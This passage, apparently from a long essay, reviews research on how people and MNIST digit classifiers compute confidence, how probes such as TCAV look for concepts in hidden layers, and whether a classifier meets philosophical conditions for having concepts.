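Each rule produces a continuous value, but people gave ratings from 1 to 4, so the researchers fitted three cut-offs for each participant to turn the values into ratings. Every rule had these same three adjustable quantities, so the AIC gaps between the rules depend only on how well each one fits. The table gives the average gap per participant.

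| What confidence depends on | Calculated from | AIC gap from the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value minus second highest | Running totals | 0 |
| Chosen digit minus the average of the others | Posteriors | 11.6 |
| Chosen digit minus the second most probable | Posteriors | 15.7 |
| Entropy, a measure of how spread out the whole list is | Posteriors | 22.4 |
| Highest value alone | Running totals | 58.7 |
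| Softmax value of the top digit | Running totals | 69.8 |
| Chosen digit alone | Posteriors | 80.6 |

The rule at the bottom of the table is a popular theory called the Bayesian confidence hypothesis. According to this theory, a person's confidence in "7" is the probability that the figure is a 7. Engineers usually interpret a classifier's highest number the same way.

The best and worst rules can give different answers about which of two images should make a person more confident. Our smudge gets 0.705 for 7, and 0.26 and 0.035 for two other digits. Suppose a noisy 4 gets 0.60 for 4, with the other 0.40 spread evenly over the remaining seven digits, or about 0.057 each. If confidence depended on the chosen digit's posterior, people would be more confident about the smudge. If it depended on the gap between the top two posteriors, they would be more confident about the 4, whose gap is 0.54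 compared with 0.445 for the smudge, because no single alternative to 4 gets much probability. The gap between the raw scores that would give these probabilities is also larger for the 4, at about 2.35 compared with 1 for the smudge.

The 11.6-point gap between the best rule and the runner-up means that the best rule made an average participant's responses, taken together, 337 times as probable as the runner-up did. That factor built up over 960 trials, so on a typical trial the best rule made the person's response only about 0.6% more probable.

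The best rule also led on some patterns in the data but not others. People were more confident about images with light noise than heavy noise (3.50 compared with 3.14), and every rule reproduced this. Two of the posterior rules fitted this pattern slightly better than the best rule, though not significantly. The best rule was the most accurate at predicting how confidence varied from digit to digit. For example, when people were right, they were most confident about 8s and least confident about 1s.

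All seven rules failed to predict how instructions to be fast or accurate would affect confidence. Average confidence was almost the same under both instructions (3.31 for speed and 3.33 for accuracy), while the winning rule predicted a rise from 3.16 to 3.58. Shekhar and colleagues think the experiment is at fault, because earlier studies did find a rise and the instructions had little effect on accuracy in this one.

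Two earlier studies, which Shekhar and colleagues summarise, compared some of the same rules in tasks with three options. Li and Ma (2020) found that the gap between the top two posteriors predicted confidence better than either the chosen option's posterior or the entropy, though their task was unusual in having no objectively correct option. Comay and colleagues (2023) used a task with correct answers, and their best rule was the chosen option's posterior minus the average of the others. Neither study tested rules based on raw evidence. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev did in a preprint, using coloured dots and three or five options, and they also found that the raw difference between the top two worked best.

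### A gap that the formulas don't predict

One pair of results in the table is puzzling. If the chosen digit has a posterior of p, the other seven digits share 1 − p, so their average is (1 − p)/7. The rule "chosen digit minus the average of the others" is therefore

p − (1 − p)/7 = (8p − 1)/7

This value depends only on p and rises whenever p rises, so the rule must put all images in the same order as the chosen digit's posterior does. The cut-offs can't separate the two rules either, because each cut-off for one has an exact equivalent for the other. For instance, dividing the images at p = 0.7 is the same as dividing them at 0.657 on the other scale. The two rules should therefore have fitted people's ratings equally well, but one was 11.6 points behind the best-fitting rule and the other was 80.6 points behind.

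Nothing in the paper's Methods section explains the difference of 69 points. Both rules use the same posteriors, number of cut-offs and fitting procedure. Perhaps the search failed to find the best cut-offs for one of them, or the program that calculated the values differed from the printed formulas. The results for the posterior rule contain at least one other error. Its average confidence on images with heavy noise is given as 3.48 for correct answers, 3.95 for mistakes and 3.27 for all answers. An overall average should not be lower than both of its parts, so the 3.95 is almost certainly a misprint.

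Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 80.6-point gap is weak evidence against the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, because the correct gap might be only 11.6 points. If either figure is right, the raw difference between the top two probabilities still performs better. The same algebra applies to the result from Comay and colleagues. With three options, their best rule equals (3p − 1)/2, so it can outperform the posterior alone only if the models also differed in another way, such as where they added noise.

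It is also unclear whether the raw evidence comes from before or after softmax. According to Rafiei and colleagues, RTNet adds up values from its last layer *after* softmax. Shekhar and colleagues describe the totals as logits or raw activations, which would normally mean values from before softmax. If Rafiei and colleagues' description is right, the winning rule takes the difference between two sums of probabilities. The result could then still count against the particular posteriors that the researchers calculated separately, but it wouldn't show that confidence is computed without probabilities.

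RTNet's design put another rule, which bases confidence on the highest total alone, at a disadvantage. The program stops as soon as one total crosses the threshold, which Shekhar and colleagues give as 3 for the fast condition and 6 for the accurate one. If each round adds at most 1 to a total, the winning total in the fast condition always lies between 3 and 4, whether the digit is clear or barely legible. The highest total therefore contains very little information about how hard an image was. It mostly reflects whether the instruction was to be fast or accurate, and this rule did predict the largest jump in confidence between the two instructions, from 2.94 to 3.77. The rule's poor fit may be due more to when RTNet stops than to how people judge their confidence.

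The comparison of rules also depends heavily on how closely RTNet resembles the human visual system. The researchers fitted its noise levels and thresholds to the average participant, and only the three confidence cut-offs varied from person to person. Replacing RTNet with each of three other networks worsened the fit by 430 to about 3,500 AIC points. The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of rule, so the rules might rank differently with a better model of human vision. RTNet did, however, predict people's behaviour best of the four networks.

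### What a rating can reveal

Even a correct rule for confidence would describe only what goes into a rating. Participants rated their confidence after pressing a key, and they may have considered other things, such as how long they had hesitated. They may also have had information that their ratings left out. For example, someone whose confidence reflects only the probabilities of a 7 and a 1 might still be able to say that a 9 was the next most likely.

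The confidence results do bear on the summary model. In that model, only the highest level of activity reaches the decision-making circuits, so confidence would have to depend on that level alone. Yeon and Rahnev suggested that it does, and that this might explain earlier findings that people ignore the evidence against their answer. In the digit experiment, the rule that uses only the highest value did badly, although RTNet's way of stopping may be part of the reason. The rule that did best also uses the value for the second most likely digit. If that rule is right, people keep at least two values when they read a noisy digit, which is closer to the two-highest model.

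Shekhar and colleagues suggest that the difference between the top two values could be a compromise, since it takes much less calculation than a full set of posteriors but is more informative than the top value alone. They also point out that the same image drives all the values, so the top two give some indication of the others.

Most of these experiments come from Dobromir Rahnev's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Rahnev has taken a side in the wider debate. The results that least support a simple summary come from Lee and colleagues, who work elsewhere. The digit experiment in particular would be more convincing if another group repeated it, though this doesn't make either set of results wrong.

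### The dispute over probabilistic perception

Rahnev set out his side in *Is perception probabilistic?*, an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree write a paper together. Janneke Jehee and Rachel Denison argue that perception is probabilistic, and Rahnev and Ned Block argue against them.

Jehee and Denison say that the brain represents a probability distribution if the distribution can be calculated from the activity of a group of neurons and later stages of processing use that information when a task calls for it. They distinguish this from using rules of thumb. A person could judge how certain to be from the contrast of an image, since faint images are usually harder to read. But looking at the image for longer also improves her information without changing the contrast, so she would miss the improvement if she relied on contrast.

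Their main evidence is the experiments by van Bergen, Walker and their colleagues on people and monkeys judging tilted patterns, because rules of thumb such as relying on contrast can't explain the results. They accept that this doesn't show how much of a distribution reaches later stages. Most of the experiments concern quantities such as the tilt of a line, whose distribution is roughly a bell curve. An average and a width fully describe a bell curve, so a brain that passed on only those two numbers would behave like one that passed on the whole distribution.

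Digits could provide a more demanding test. They are separate categories, so "probably a 7, possibly a 1" has no average or width. A short summary would have to leave out part of the list, and a well-designed experiment could detect what was missing. Jehee and Denison would be surprised if the brain's methods changed completely between perception and decision, though they expect some information to be lost on the way.

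Rahnev and Block reply that "probabilistic perception" can mean two very different things. In the *strong* sense, the brain assigns probabilities to everything a person could perceive, and these obey the axioms of probability. In the *weak* sense, an experimenter can describe a particular behaviour as taking account of both a best estimate and its uncertainty. They think all the evidence so far concerns the weak sense and gives almost no support to the strong one.

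Pea plants would count as probabilistic in the weak sense. So would an imaginary single-celled organism with two sensors, one that detects a food and one that happens to respond more strongly when the first sensor is more precise. If the organism moves forward whenever the two signals add up to more than some threshold, an observer could describe it as approaching food only when it is sure the food is there.

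The strong view also has to specify which possibilities the brain assigns probabilities to. People keep learning new categories, so a complete list would have to include things they have never met. If the list contains only familiar categories, and their probabilities already sum to one, it is unclear how the brain could detect that something belongs to none of them. A digit classifier has the same difficulty when someone gives it a letter A. Its ten outputs obey the axioms of probability, and they are in the network itself, not just in an experimenter's description. But their scope is too narrow for strong probabilistic perception, which Rahnev and Block define as covering everything an organism can perceive.

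Rahnev and Block favour a simpler account, in which perception produces one interpretation and an estimate of how uncertain it is. For the smudge, this would be "a 7, fairly certain". They think this fits conscious experience well, because people see only one reading of an ambiguous figure at a time. Jehee and Denison say their argument is about perceptual processing, not conscious perception, so even if they are right, Block's question of why perception doesn't seem probabilistic remains open.

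Rahnev and Block also say that how many interpretations the brain keeps is a separate issue from whether it represents probabilities. A brain could keep several interpretations and rank them without using probabilities. So Lee and colleagues' finding that people sometimes keep all four colours counts against the idea that only one interpretation is ever available, but it doesn't establish the strong view.

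Both sides accept that people's decisions draw on graded information as well as the label. People may be able to use less of the distribution than a network can, and how much they can use seems to depend on the task. In the colour experiments, participants behaved as if they had kept one colour in some tasks and all four in others, but their concepts of red and green presumably stayed the same. How much of a distribution someone can use is therefore a poor guide to whether they have a concept, and the same should hold for a classifier.

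## What a digit classifier has learned about digits

If the spread of numbers in an answer is a poor guide to whether someone has a concept, we can look instead at what produces the answer. An MNIST network with a hidden layer of 128 units computes 128 numbers for every image, the layer's activations, before it computes any scores. Some pattern in these activations might stand for a closed loop, or for the bar that some people put through a 7, although none of the ten outputs does.

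### How to look for a concept in a hidden layer

The usual tool is a probe, a small second classifier that receives a layer's activations instead of the image. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, describe the standard procedure. For loops in digits, it would go like this:

1. Collect some images of digits that have a loop and some that don't.
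2. Run them through the trained network as far as the chosen layer and record the activations. The network's own weights stay fixed.
3. Train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart, usually with a straight boundary.
4. Test the probe on new images. If it separates them well, researchers count this as evidence that the network has learned the concept.

Suppose the layer had only two units, and their activations were near (4, 1) for images with a loop and near (1, 2) for the others. A probe could double the first activation, subtract the second and subtract 4. The result would be about 3 for images with a loop and about −4 for the others, so its sign would identify the loops. The probe's weights, (2, −1), define a direction in which activations become more loop-like. Researchers call this direction a concept activation vector.

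A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about loops, but not that the rest of the network uses it. A 2018 method called TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") adds a check for that. The idea is to move the activations for an image of an 8 a short way along the vector, say from (4, 1) to (4.2, 0.9), and let the later layers compute the output from there. If the probability of 8 rises, the answer is sensitive to the concept. In practice, researchers calculate the slope of the probability in that direction, and the TCAV score for loops and 8s is the share of 8s for which the slope is positive. Freiesleben reports that TCAV found one network using colours such as red to classify fire engines, and another using gender to classify aprons.

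### Loops, lines and curves in MNIST networks

TCAV needs a straight boundary between images with the concept and images without it. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that there is no reason to expect a network's activations to allow one. Their example uses striped animals, but digits work too. Suppose a layer with two units puts 0 and 8, which have loops, at opposite corners of a square, and 1 and 7, which don't, at the other two. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can tell all four digits apart. But no straight line has 0 and 8 on one side and 1 and 7 on the other. A straight probe for loops would therefore fail, even though the layer puts images with and without loops in different places.

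Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore fit a region instead of a direction. For any point in the layer, they measure its average closeness to the examples that have the concept and subtract its average closeness to the examples that don't. The region for loops is roughly where the result is positive.

They tested this on a small MNIST network with four concepts (loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature), using 200 images with each concept and 200 without. Regions identified the concepts in new images more accurately than straight boundaries did, especially in the deeper layers. The share of each digit's images that fell inside each region had a correlation of 1.00 with the true share that had the concept, compared with 0.60 for TCAV scores. TCAV missed the curvature of 2s, for example.

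But the first score measures whether a concept is present in the activations, while the second measures whether it pushes the output towards a particular digit. A network could encode the curve of a 2 without relying on it to recognise 2s, so a low TCAV score isn't necessarily a mistake.

In a short 2025 pilot study, *In Search of Meaning*, Bíla and Farkaš followed such concepts through a whole network. They trained networks on MNIST and fitted regions for a set of human concepts at each of three layers. They also had a program group each layer's activations into clusters, without human labels, and fitted regions to those clusters. Both kinds of region became more accurate from the first layer to the last, and the regions for clusters were more accurate than those for human concepts.

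As Bíla and Farkaš acknowledge, the second result follows partly from the definition of a cluster, whose points lie close together. Images that share a human concept could instead be scattered all over the layer. Bíla and Farkaš take the rise in accuracy as a sign that the network gradually separates concepts connected with particular digits, but they did not alter the activations to test whether the networks used any of these concepts.

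The rise may simply reflect how closely the concepts match the digits. Crabbé and van der Schaar deliberately chose concepts that go unambiguously with particular digits, and Bíla and Farkaš also describe theirs as related to a digit or a set of digits. If every 8 counts as having a loop and no 1 does, a layer that separates the ten digits will also let a flexible probe separate digits with loops from those without, even if nothing in the network responds to loops as such.

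The same reasoning would give the network a concept of evenness. A probe for even numbers could add up the network's probabilities for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and output "even" when the total was above 0.5. For our smudge the total is about zero, because 7, 1 and 9 are all odd. This probe would be about as accurate as the classifier, yet nobody gave the network any information about even numbers. Evenness would probably pass a TCAV test too, since moving the activations towards "even" would tend to raise the probability of 8 and lower that of 3 or 9.

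Results from Konz and colleagues fit this explanation. They probed networks trained on photographs for two concepts: snakes, which corresponded to 17 of the training labels, and a change from fine detail to smooth areas within an image, which corresponded to none. Probes for snakes became steadily more accurate with depth, while probes for the change in detail were most accurate in the middle of the network and then got worse. So we should expect probes for a concept tied to the labels to become more accurate towards the output.

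A more demanding test for digits would use a concept that varies within one digit, such as the bar on a 7. If a probe could distinguish barred 7s from plain ones in a late layer, that distinction couldn't be a by-product of separating 7s from other digits. *ConceptFlow* (2025) at least breaks digits into smaller parts. It labels MNIST with 21 concepts on three levels, from basic strokes through shapes such as corners to the ten digits, and traces how concepts in one layer contribute to concepts in the next.

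### Single units

An older approach looks for concepts in individual units. In network dissection, a method from 2017, researchers use photographs in which people have marked the areas that show, for example, an airplane. They find the areas of each photograph where a unit responds most strongly and compare them with the marked areas using intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

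Freiesleben thinks the results are much weaker than their reputation. The method counts a unit as a detector for a concept if the measure is above 0.04. Two regions of 52 pixels each would reach that threshold by sharing only 4 pixels, because together they would cover 100. The best units that the inventors showed reached only about 0.3. In one network, as many as 37 units counted as airplane detectors.

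Freiesleben proposes that part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must become active when the network receives examples of the concept, and removing or changing it must affect what the concept contributes to the network's predictions. Network dissection tests only the first condition. When its inventors later removed units, the network's accuracy on the class most affected fell by about 8% on average, though in one case by 50%. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference to how well the network recognised airplanes.

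Some units also respond to several unrelated things, such as the heads of cats and the fronts of cars. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) allows for this by clustering the image patches that activate a unit most strongly and labelling each cluster separately. For some units, the strongest responses follow no consistent pattern.

Networks could still have concepts, because a pattern across many units could represent a loop even if no single unit did. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use, but don't store the human ones in single units. He points out that engineers routinely reuse layers trained for one task on another, with very little new data. This would hardly work if the layers had learned only accidental features of the first set of images.

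### What the examples leave open

The user of a probe chooses the examples, which may share more than the user intended. Freiesleben imagines someone looking for the concept of a basketball with pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The resulting vector may represent the color orange. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, connects this problem with a point the philosopher W. V. Quine made about language. The same part of an image fits many descriptions, so where a person sees an airplane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

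On MNIST, Crabbé and van der Schaar calculated which pixels mattered for each concept, and the results for loops and curvature had a correlation of 0.71. They take this as a good sign, since loops are curved. But it could also mean that the region for "loop" is partly a region for round shapes in general. Testing a triangle drawn with three straight strokes, which is closed but not curved, would help decide between the two explanations.

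Räz adds that a method with a fixed list of concepts can only return something from that list, so if the right concept is missing, the best match will be wrong. He recommends combining several methods and using artificial images. This would be easy for digits. Someone could draw thousands of pairs of 7s that differ only in the bar and check whether the probe responds only to the bar.

Still, Räz thinks these methods provide evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, which he counts as part of a concept's meaning. If a network learns that fur and paws are useful for recognising both cats and dogs, it has information about how the concepts "cat" and "dog" are related, as well as which images belong to each.

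López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, is more favourable still. He concentrates on networks that learned to sort pictures of scenes, such as dining rooms and airports. People labelled the scenes but not the objects in them, yet some units came to respond to objects such as chairs and airplanes. López-Rubio concludes that such categories belong to the structure of the images and don't depend on human knowledge or language. But a dining room is a room with a table and chairs, so anyone who labels dining rooms indirectly provides information about furniture.

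His best evidence comes from networks that generate scenes. When researchers activate the units for a kind of object, an object of that kind appears in the picture and its surroundings change to match. If they add a window, for example, reflections may appear on other things in the room. Switching units off can make an object vanish. The network often fails to add an object where it would be out of place, such as a door in the sky. Because changing these units changes what the network does with the category, they come much closer to meeting Freiesleben's second condition than the airplane detectors do.

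López-Rubio uses "concept" in a deliberately thin sense, and he says a person has to decide, after training, which concept a unit's category corresponds to. His categories are regions with fuzzy edges. Several units usually cover the same category with slightly different boundaries, so nearly all of them respond to a typical chair, but only some respond to an odd one. If MNIST networks are similar, nearly all the units involved in recognising 7s would respond to a clean 7, but only some would respond to our smudge.

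### Digits that two networks read differently

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to give it images unlike those it trained on. Good classifiers label nearly all ordinary MNIST digits the same way, so those digits can't show which classifier works most like a person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, solved this problem by building digit images that two networks label differently.

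They first replaced softmax with a separate output between 0 and 1 for each digit. A network could then report two digits in an image, or none, and didn't have to force a letter A into one of ten labels. To make an image that network A reads as a 7 and network B reads as a 3, they started with random noise and changed the pixels gradually to raise this score:

score = the smallest of: A's value for 7, 1 − A's value for 3, B's value for 3, 1 − B's value for 7

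If network A gave 0.9 for 7 and 0.05 for 3, and network B gave 0.8 for 3 and 0.1 for 7, the score would be 0.8. Golan and colleagues kept only images that scored at least 0.75. For any such image, at least one of the two networks must disagree with a person.

The researchers compared nine models trained on MNIST. Thirty people looked at 720 of the controversial images and 100 ordinary test digits, and rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%. The researchers then calculated how strongly each model's values correlated with each person's ratings.

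| Model | How it recognises a digit | Match with people, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) | Ten generative networks, one for each digit, each of which searches for its best match to the image | Best |
| Kernel density model | Likelihoods based on how close the pixels are to those of the training images of each digit | Second |
| Capsule network with reconstruction | Redraws the image as each digit and compares the results with the original | Third |
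| Discriminative network trained on altered digits (one version) | Maps images to labels | Fourth |
| Five other discriminative networks | Map images to labels | Significantly worse |

When two ordinary discriminative networks disagreed, one confidently detecting a 7 and the other a 3, the image usually looked meaningless to people. This happened even with a network that had also trained on non-digit images. When a discriminative network disagreed with one of the first three models in the table, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and people agreed with that model rather than the discriminative network.

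ABS's lead does not appear to come from using a separate network for each digit, since ten separate discriminative networks did no better than one. ABS also kept its lead when the researchers built the images from real MNIST digits instead of noise.

On the 100 ordinary digits, however, the discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better than ABS or the kernel density model did. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did, so none of them recognises digits exactly as people do.

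These results support one part of the Bayesian account of human recognition. ABS computes likelihoods, and if people do too, that would explain why they reject noise that a discriminative network confidently classifies as a 7. But a similarity between people and ABS doesn't help to show that ordinary classifiers have concepts as people do, because ordinary classifiers don't compute likelihoods.

An instrumentalist can accept these results, since Golan and colleagues compared only judgments. The kernel density model's success is another reason for caution. It came second, although it only compares pixels with stored examples and contains nothing about strokes, loops or how people write. In a second experiment, with small photographs instead of digits, it came last, and the best model was a network trained both to classify images and to model what they look like.

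### Changes too small to see

People and networks can also give different labels to images that look completely normal. In a well-known example from 2014, which Freiesleben describes, researchers added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The photograph looked the same to a person, but the classifier now labelled it a gibbon.

The arithmetic of weighted sums helps explain this. Imagine a digit classifier without hidden layers, in which the lead of 7 over 1 is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Someone who knows the weights can change each pixel by 0.05 in whichever direction lowers the lead, which then falls by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 3.92. The lead for our smudge was 1, so it would drop to −2.92, making the label 1 about 18.5 times as probable as 7. Random changes of the same size would mostly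 cancel and typically shift the lead by only about 0.14. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them in a similar way.

Freiesleben prefers an explanation from a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues to the view that the network has learned only accidents of the training images. They argue that networks also pick up patterns that people don't use but that reliably go with a category, even in new images. For example, a classifier may recognize a sweater by its typical fine texture, where a person would look at the shape. Freiesleben thinks the mistake with the panda still shows that the network gives such patterns too much weight, because the animal's shape should have outweighed them.

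If a concept is just a rule for membership, the altered images show that the network's rule differs from a person's. The two rules give the same answer for nearly every digit that anyone would write, but different answers for some images that look exactly like those digits. Training on altered digits can bring the rules closer together. The fourth model in the table was trained this way, and some of the controversial images built with it contained traces of digits that people could recognise.

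### How closely networks match people now

Most recent comparisons use photographs, and many look at which mistakes people and networks share. The usual measure, error consistency, compares how often two readers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each misread 10 out of 100 digits. By chance, they would both be right on 81% of the digits and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they share five of their mistakes, they agree on 90%, and κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44.

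On one widely used set of distorted photographs, κ between people is only about 0.39. *LAION-C* (2025) tested newer networks on a different set of distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for networks compared with people, and concluded that the differences in behaviour are "still quite large". Because the two sets of images differ, the 0.45 doesn't show that a network agrees with people more than people agree with each other. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that the highest possible κ depends on how far apart the two readers' accuracies are. κ also counts two readers as agreeing when one takes a 7 for a 1 and the other takes it for a 9, because both are wrong.

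*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) also compares the answers that models and people give. In one test, ten people named objects from their silhouettes, and the researchers checked how often a model gave the most common human answer. A model's score did not simply follow its accuracy. When most people misread a silhouette, a model that names it correctly is more accurate but less like them.

Researchers have also returned to the contrast between generative and discriminative models. The models that Golan and colleagues compared differed in many ways besides how they were trained. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the network's design the same and changed only what it was trained to do. They used the fact that a model of images and labels together has two parts:

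log P(image, label) = log P(label | image) + log P(image)

The same scores can provide both. Softmax turns them into a probability for each digit, and the sum of their exponentials is used as a measure of how probable the image is under the model. For our smudge, this sum was 77.4. Lowering all of the smudge's scores by 7 would leave the softmax probabilities unchanged but reduce the sum to 0.07, making the image about 1,100 times less probable under the model.

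Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions, from purely discriminative (a weight of 0 on the second part) to purely generative (a weight of 1), and compared them with people in six kinds of test, none of which used digits. The version closest to people always had a weight between these extremes, usually 0.5 or 0.6. In a test of how glossy surfaces look, where earlier research had favoured a generative model, the purely discriminative version beat the purely generative one. They also cite evidence that blurring the images given to a discriminative network can reproduce part of the advantage of generative models. Something similar could explain part of ABS's lead.

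This doesn't refute the Bayesian account. The purely generative version learns only what images look like, without their labels, so it is a poor stand-in for ABS, which has a separate model of each digit. Applying Bayes' rule to digits requires a model of images and labels together, which is roughly what a network learns when both parts have equal weight. The match isn't exact, because the researchers rescaled the two parts during training, but a best weight near the middle roughly fits the Bayesian account.

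One of the six tests compared the networks' probabilities with the spread of labels people gave to the same small photographs. The best weight on this test was 0.8. Purely discriminative networks got the most common label right but gave too little probability to the other labels.

Similar data now exist for digits. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers generated ambiguous digits that networks were unsure of or disagreed about, and asked people what number each one showed. After excluding unreliable participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people to 19,943 images. That is about six answers per image, so the spread for any one image is rough. If 20 people read our smudge, fourteen might say 7, five might say 1 and one might say 9. Those proportions would be close to the classifier's 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035, even if every reader saw just one digit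 and had no doubt about it.

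## What having a concept requires, and whether a classifier meets it

A classifier whose probabilities matched the spread of people's answers would sort digits much as a group of people does. Whether it would also have their concepts depends on what a concept requires besides sorting, and philosophers and psychologists have proposed several conditions. A plain digit classifier, trained only to attach ten labels to MNIST images, meets the least demanding of these conditions and fails most of the others.

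### Sorting and similarity

The least demanding account uses the thin sense of "concept", in which sorting things reliably is enough. Freiesleben calls this the abstractional role of a concept. One advantage is that it covers animals and infants, who can't tell anyone what they think. A digit classifier easily meets this requirement, at least for digits like those it trained on.

But very simple devices pass too. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) discusses an automatic door with an electric eye, which opens for people and stays shut otherwise. Hardly anyone would say the door has the concept of a person. Sorting can also succeed for the wrong reason. Freiesleben mentions a network that did well at distinguishing huskies from wolves in its photographs, but did so by the snow in the background, which has nothing to do with being a wolf.

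Many psychologists think people sort by similarity. They compare a new figure with a summary of what 7s are typically like (a prototype) or with particular 7s they remember (exemplars). This explains Rosch's findings about typicality, which would be puzzling if concepts were strict definitions. In a standard model by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, similarity falls off exponentially with distance, and the probability of choosing a category is its share of the total similarity. Suppose a reader has one prototype for each digit, and our smudge is at a distance of 1 from the prototype for 7, 2 from the one for 1, 4 from the one for 9, and very far from the rest. The probability that she calls it a 7 is then

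exp(−1) ÷ [exp(−1) + exp(−2) + exp(−4)] = 0.368 ÷ 0.522 = 0.705 (rounded)

This is softmax with negative distances as the scores, and it gives the same vector as before. If similarity accounts are right, we should expect a system that has concepts to produce graded numbers over labels, so a classifier's list of probabilities doesn't show that it lacks concepts.

However, similarity may explain how people recognise things without explaining what their concepts are. In 1983 the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447. Yet people know that 447 is just as odd as 3, so their concept of an odd number must include something besides resemblance to typical odd numbers, such as a rule about dividing by two.

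### The parrot that says "red"

Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red. It might do this as reliably as a person. The philosopher Robert Brandom, who builds on the work of Wilfrid Sellars, argues that the parrot still lacks the concept, because it doesn't infer anything from what it says. A person who calls something red has to accept that it is coloured, can't also call it green all over, and can give reasons if someone disagrees. On this view, having a concept means being able to use it in inferences.

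A digit classifier resembles the trained parrot. Raising the probability of "7" lowers the others, but this isn't an inference from "this is a 7" to "this isn't a 1", because softmax does the same with any set of labels. If an engineer added an eleventh label, "odd number", raising the probability of "7" would lower that label's probability too, although 7 is an odd number. The formula causes this, and the network hasn't learned which descriptions exclude one another.

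The inferential account has to limit how many inferences a concept requires. If all of them counted, a child who had never seen a barred 7 would have a different concept of 7 from her teacher's, and almost no two people would share any concept. Boge uses a more modest proposal by Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, who based it on the abilities of a parrot named Alex. When the psychologist Irene Pepperberg asked Alex in what respect two objects were the same or different, he could answer for colour and shape, even with objects he had never seen.

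Newen and Bartels conclude that having a concept requires at least a small network of others, which they call a minimal semantic net. To have the concept of red, an animal must also have concepts of another colour and of two contrasting properties of a different kind, such as round and square. It can then represent something as red and round, or red and square. They attribute such a net to an animal if doing so is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour. This standard doesn't rule out machines in advance.

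For digits, the smallest net might contain 7, 1, thick and thin. A reader who has these concepts can notice that two figures are both 7s but differ in thickness. The classifier only identifies the digit. Its hidden layers may well respond differently to thick and thin strokes, but the program can't use that difference to answer a question about thickness. It therefore meets this condition less well than Alex does.

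### Combining concepts

The philosopher Gareth Evans held that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. He called this the *generality constraint*. For example, someone who can think that the first figure is a 7 and that the second is smudged should also be able to think that the first is smudged and that the second is a 7. If she can't, it's doubtful that she has a separate concept of being smudged. She might have only a single, undivided response to one particular figure.

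Combining concepts is another difficulty for the view that concepts are prototypes. In Fodor's well-known example, a goldfish is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a very typical fish. People understand "pet fish" by combining two concepts, yet they can't get its prototype just by combining the prototypes of "pet" and "fish".

A plain classifier has almost nothing to combine. Its ten possible answers are all about the image it has just received. If it receives two images in turn, it can label the first 7 and the second 1, but it can reverse those labels only if the images change.

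The philosopher Elisabeth Camp thinks that concepts require some independence from the current stimulus. She imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. The most natural explanation is that the first dog represents the other two dogs and the two roles, and can combine these representations in different ways. Many animals can also represent a distant place and find a new route to it, so they aren't limited to representing what is in front of them.

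People use the concept of a 7 in this way too. Someone who has lost a scrap of paper can still wonder whether the last digit on it was a 7 or a 1. The digit classifier can't do this, because it computes nothing about 7s until it receives an image.

### Fodor's conditions as tests

Fodor treats concepts as parts of thoughts to explain why people can recombine them. The thought that John loves Mary has a part for John, and the thought that Joe loves John has the same part in another position. He lists five conditions on concepts: they act as mental causes and effects, they apply to things in the world, they are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, many of them are learned, and different people can share the same one.

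Lovering and Pavlick turned most of these conditions into four tests for neural networks. They assumed that networks learn. Their images showed small rectangles, ovals or polygons, with clean or fuzzy edges, arranged horizontally, vertically or in a ring. This gave 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with 1,000 training images and a made-up name. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges.

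The study tested five networks. Three had already been trained on large collections of photographs, in two cases with captions. The other two were trained only on the new images. The study then used linear probes to detect the class and its parts.

| Test | What a network must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Give the right class when only the layout, shape or edge changes | About 98% correct |
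| Reuse | Represent "vertical" in the same way whatever the shape | About 75% correct on new combinations after the narrowest training of the detectors, and better after more varied training |
| Modularity | Keep "oval" intact when researchers remove the layout | Largely passed |
| Causation | Lose the ability to tell layouts apart when researchers remove the layout | All five failed |

The reuse test partly addresses the worry that a probe for a concept may only be recovering the training labels. For each concept, Lovering and Pavlick trained a detector on some classes and tested it on others. A detector trained to label 2 as even and 3 as odd shouldn't be expected to label 8 as even and 9 as odd unless the network represents evenness the same way for both pairs. An MNIST network would probably fail that test, although an ordinary probe for evenness would succeed.

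The grounding result also held fairly well when colour was misleading. In one version, 99% of the training images in each class shared a colour. When colour no longer matched the class, networks that had already trained on photographs still named about 75% of images correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

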